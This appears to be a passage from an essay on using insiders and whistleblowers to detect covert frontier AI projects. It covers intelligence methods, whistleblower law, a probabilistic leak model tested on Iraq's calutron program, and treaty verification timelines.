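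*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies begin with the people and organizations most likely to do banned research. The United States did something similar when it watched people in the Iranian and Pakistani nuclear programs around 1991. The paper also proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project, which could deter researchers from joining a real one. Stings might also frighten honest informants, because they can't be sure who is offering to help them.

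The proposals largely agree, but they are not independent. Wasil and his co-authors credit Mauricio Baker, lead author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, with the idea of regular meetings with employees. Peter Barnett co-wrote both their paper and the MIRI draft, and MIRI is also one of the institutions behind an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). None of the evidence above comes from testing these methods on a hidden AI project. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence as highly feasible for governments to use within a year, but this rating doesn't cover how much they would find.

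### Who would know what?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the kinds of staff who would know about an undeclared facility. What each could honestly report depends on the job:

| Insider | Could report | Would often not know |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and electricians | Location, size, power supply, cooling | What the computers are for |
| Chip suppliers and installers | Type and number of chips, delivery address | What the chips run |
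| Operators, maintenance staff and guards | Whether the halls are full and running | Which model is training |
| AI researchers and engineers | The model, its purpose, the scale of training | Where the chips are |
| Officials, finance and legal staff | Who ordered and paid for the project, and what they hid | Technical details |

Technicians at an enrichment plant work beside the machines, but AI researchers can work from another city, so the people who know what a project is doing may never meet those who know where it is. An intelligence service might need one source to locate the facility and another to identify its purpose, or a single official who knows the whole plan. It would also have to stop sources from guessing about what they don't know. An electrician, for example, could describe a 100-megawatt substation well but would know little about the model it powers.

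The number of potential sources is fairly large for now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most people who build and maintain data centers. Scher and his co-authors put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. If several well-known researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs at the same time, that would be suspicious even if none of them talked.

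As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a covert project will need fewer people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests training these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove this behavior, but whoever removed it would be another person who knew about the project.

Hiding a facility can also increase the number of people who know about it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large underwater site might stay completely hidden once running, but that outsiders would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance. Detecting it then requires satellites to watch cable-laying ships and fabrication yards, whose crews and workers are also potential sources. Few companies have built data centers underwater, so an intelligence service would know where to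 look for informants. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass the work off as mining.

### Hiding from a regulator and hiding for a state

A company might hide a data center, or what it is doing there, from its own government. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that companies may want secrecy if their AI systems begin to automate AI research and quickly produce far more powerful systems. It lists leaks among the obstacles to secrecy and predicts that the risk will grow with the importance of the development and the number of people who know about it.

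An employee who reports such a company risks her job, her reputation and a lawsuit. The law can reduce those risks, but only for certain people and certain reports. In the European Union, Recital 172 of the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the act, as Scher et al. point out. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. That would cover many safety researchers but probably not an electrician, who would have to rely on general employment law. The SEC's whistleblower program covers securities violations, so it might help an employee whose company had misled investors, but not one who reported only that the company had kept a building secret.

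No treaty requires states to declare AI data centers, so a person who reveals a hidden one may have no violation to report, even if the project is alarming.

Someone inside a secret national project takes a much greater risk by reporting it. Her government may treat the report as treason, and Iran hanged Akbari for espionage. Domestic whistleblower law is unlikely to protect her from her own government. Another country can offer asylum, but she has to get out first, probably with her family. She may also not want to report the project, because she agrees with its aims or believes that a rival country is cheating too.

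The proposed visits to inspectors are also weaker against a state, because the state decides whom to send and could leave secret staff off the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the list against publications and social media, and points out that anyone who took part in the deception could expose it. Such checks might work for famous researchers, but they are less likely to reveal a group of young engineers whom a military laboratory hired straight from university.

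*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important by flooding other channels with noise and disinformation. But it warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where a foreign intelligence officer will meet an agent. A state with an advanced secret AI project might be unusually good at this.

### A simple model of leaks

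Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of revealing it in any year, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one leak in t years is then

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

Choosing p is difficult. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated it from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program; the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left men with syphilis untreated; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM and Tuskegee each gave a p of about 4 in a million, while the FBI case gave 245 in a million, about 60 times as high.

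Applying the formula to those two values gives these chances of a leak:

| People who know | 1 year, low p | 5 years, low p | 1 year, high p | 5 years, high p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 22% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 10% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 27,000 | 10% | 42% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

With 1,000 insiders, a five-year secret is either nearly safe or more likely than not to come out, depending on which scandal supplies p.

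The low value of p is uncertain. For PRISM, Grimes divided by all 30,000 employees of the agency, although he thought far fewer knew about the program. If 1,000 knew, p would be 30 times higher. He deliberately used the larger number to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would fail even if the conspirators were very good at keeping secrets. But he concedes that p could also be too high, because his sample can't include secrets that never came out. It could be lower still in a dictatorship, since none of his leakers faced execution.

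His mathematics also drew criticism. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the equations flawed and the input values "completely unsupportable". The original version allowed the total chance of exposure to fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because exposure cannot be undone. Grimes fixed this in *Correction* (2016) and noted that the results for groups of constant size still stood.

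Even for groups of constant size, Grimes's formula oddly never allows more than one expected leak a year, so a million conspirators would still have about a 37 percent chance of keeping a secret for a year. The simpler formula above has no such limit, and the two agree closely when N times p is small. Grimes used the same expression in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

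### Testing the model on Iraq

If all 27,000 people in Davis and Kay's estimate had known about Iraq's calutrons for the nine years before the engineer fled in May 1991, the model would predict about one leak with the low p and about 60 with the high p. The single defector seems to fit the low p.

But most of the 27,000 probably didn't know that Iraq was building calutrons. A machinist could make an iron disk without learning that it was part of a magnet, or what the magnet was for. If only 1,000 people understood the method, the high p implies about two leaks in nine years and an 11 percent chance of none, which is unlikely but not absurd. Nobody can use Iraq to choose between the two values without knowing how many people understood what they were working on.

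No defector is publicly known from the nine years before May 1991, but at least three insiders had left by late September. If all three left within those five months, and the program still employed 27,000 people, the rate was about 270 per million people per year, slightly above Grimes's high p. Three cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the increase makes a constant p hard to believe. Iraq had just lost a war, and American officials and UN inspectors were eager to hear from anyone who knew about its weapons.

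*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members have little to lose and much to gain by defecting. Offers of asylum and payment are meant to make a secret project more defectible, while threats against an insider's family are meant to make it less so.

Fear also breaks the assumption that insiders decide independently, because the same security service watches all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that a project's 1,000 insiders all have the low p or all have the high one. The chance of a leak over five years is then 36 percent, the average of the two results in the table. Averaging the two values of p first, which treats the insiders' risks as independent, gives 46 percent.

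The model also assumes that one leak is enough, but outsiders can dismiss a warning, as they did with Gsponer's about Iraq and the 1959 report about Israel's Negev site. If they take only one leak in five seriously, the five-year chance of exposure for 1,000 people at the high value of p falls from 71 to 22 percent. Rewards may bring in more true reports but will also attract invented ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests paying only for claims that someone else can confirm.

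### How soon would a leak have to come?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement in which the leading country pauses AI development while the trailing country secretly continues. If the cheating begins immediately, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up. If both comply for two years first, it needs only 5.74 months, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time.

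These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but even the high value of p looks inadequate. For 1,000 insiders, it gives a 22 percent chance of a leak within 12 months and an 11 percent chance within 5.74 months. After a leak, the leader would still have to check the report. At Fordow, about 17 months passed between the agent's report and the public announcement.

Reports from construction workers could improve these odds. The model's timeline starts when the cheater resumes secret development, but building a new hidden data center would require construction workers well before that. A report from one of them would be more valuable than a researcher's report a year later, even though the construction worker would know less. This advantage disappears if the cheater uses an existing data center.

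### Estimates of detection

Public research offers little basis for estimating how likely a covert AI project is to be detected. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions how large the risk is and what governments could do to detect such projects. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, detection depends a great deal on how well intelligence agencies can combine their methods, which is hard to judge from public information. The paper concludes that a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but that a hidden one can't be ruled out.

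Its most useful number comes from counting chips. Of 20.2 million chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A hidden facility could therefore hold roughly a million chips at most, but that limit is ten times the 100,000 that would already be hard to conceal, and the count doesn't measure how likely anyone is to report such a site.

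Silence from insiders is weak evidence of compliance unless inspectors have good reason to think that insiders in that country would talk. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a secret project with 1,000 insiders, and five years pass without a report. Her estimate should fall to about 3 percent with the high p, but only to 9.8 percent with the low p.

### How far to rely on insiders

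The best argument for relying on insiders is that some of them know what a project is for. Governments can also start looking for them now, whereas tamper-proof monitoring devices for AI chips still need years of development. Insiders can help even when such devices exist, because a state would need engineers to tamper with the devices, and any of those engineers could talk.

The risk of a leak might also restrain a government even if no insider ever reports its project. To prevent leaks, the government would have to keep its staff small, limit what each person knows, and turn away talented people it didn't trust. These precautions would probably slow the project, though less so as AI systems replace staff.

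Relying on insiders is hardest to justify where verification matters most, in a determined state with a loyal, closely watched staff. Nobody knows how likely an insider in such a state is to talk, and the Iraqi record suggests that the chance can stay very low until the government weakens. An agreement that depended mainly on whistleblowers would work best against companies and open societies, so it could put the more open country at a disadvantage. Insiders make more sense as a source of leads, alongside chip records and inspections.

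A lead is useful only if someone can follow it up. Under the MIRI draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal call for an inspection, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Moving 100,000 chips unnoticed in that time would be very hard, although deleting a model might not be. But a council whose first members are the United States and China must agree to the call by consensus. If an insider reported a hidden facility in either country, the accused government could block the inspection.
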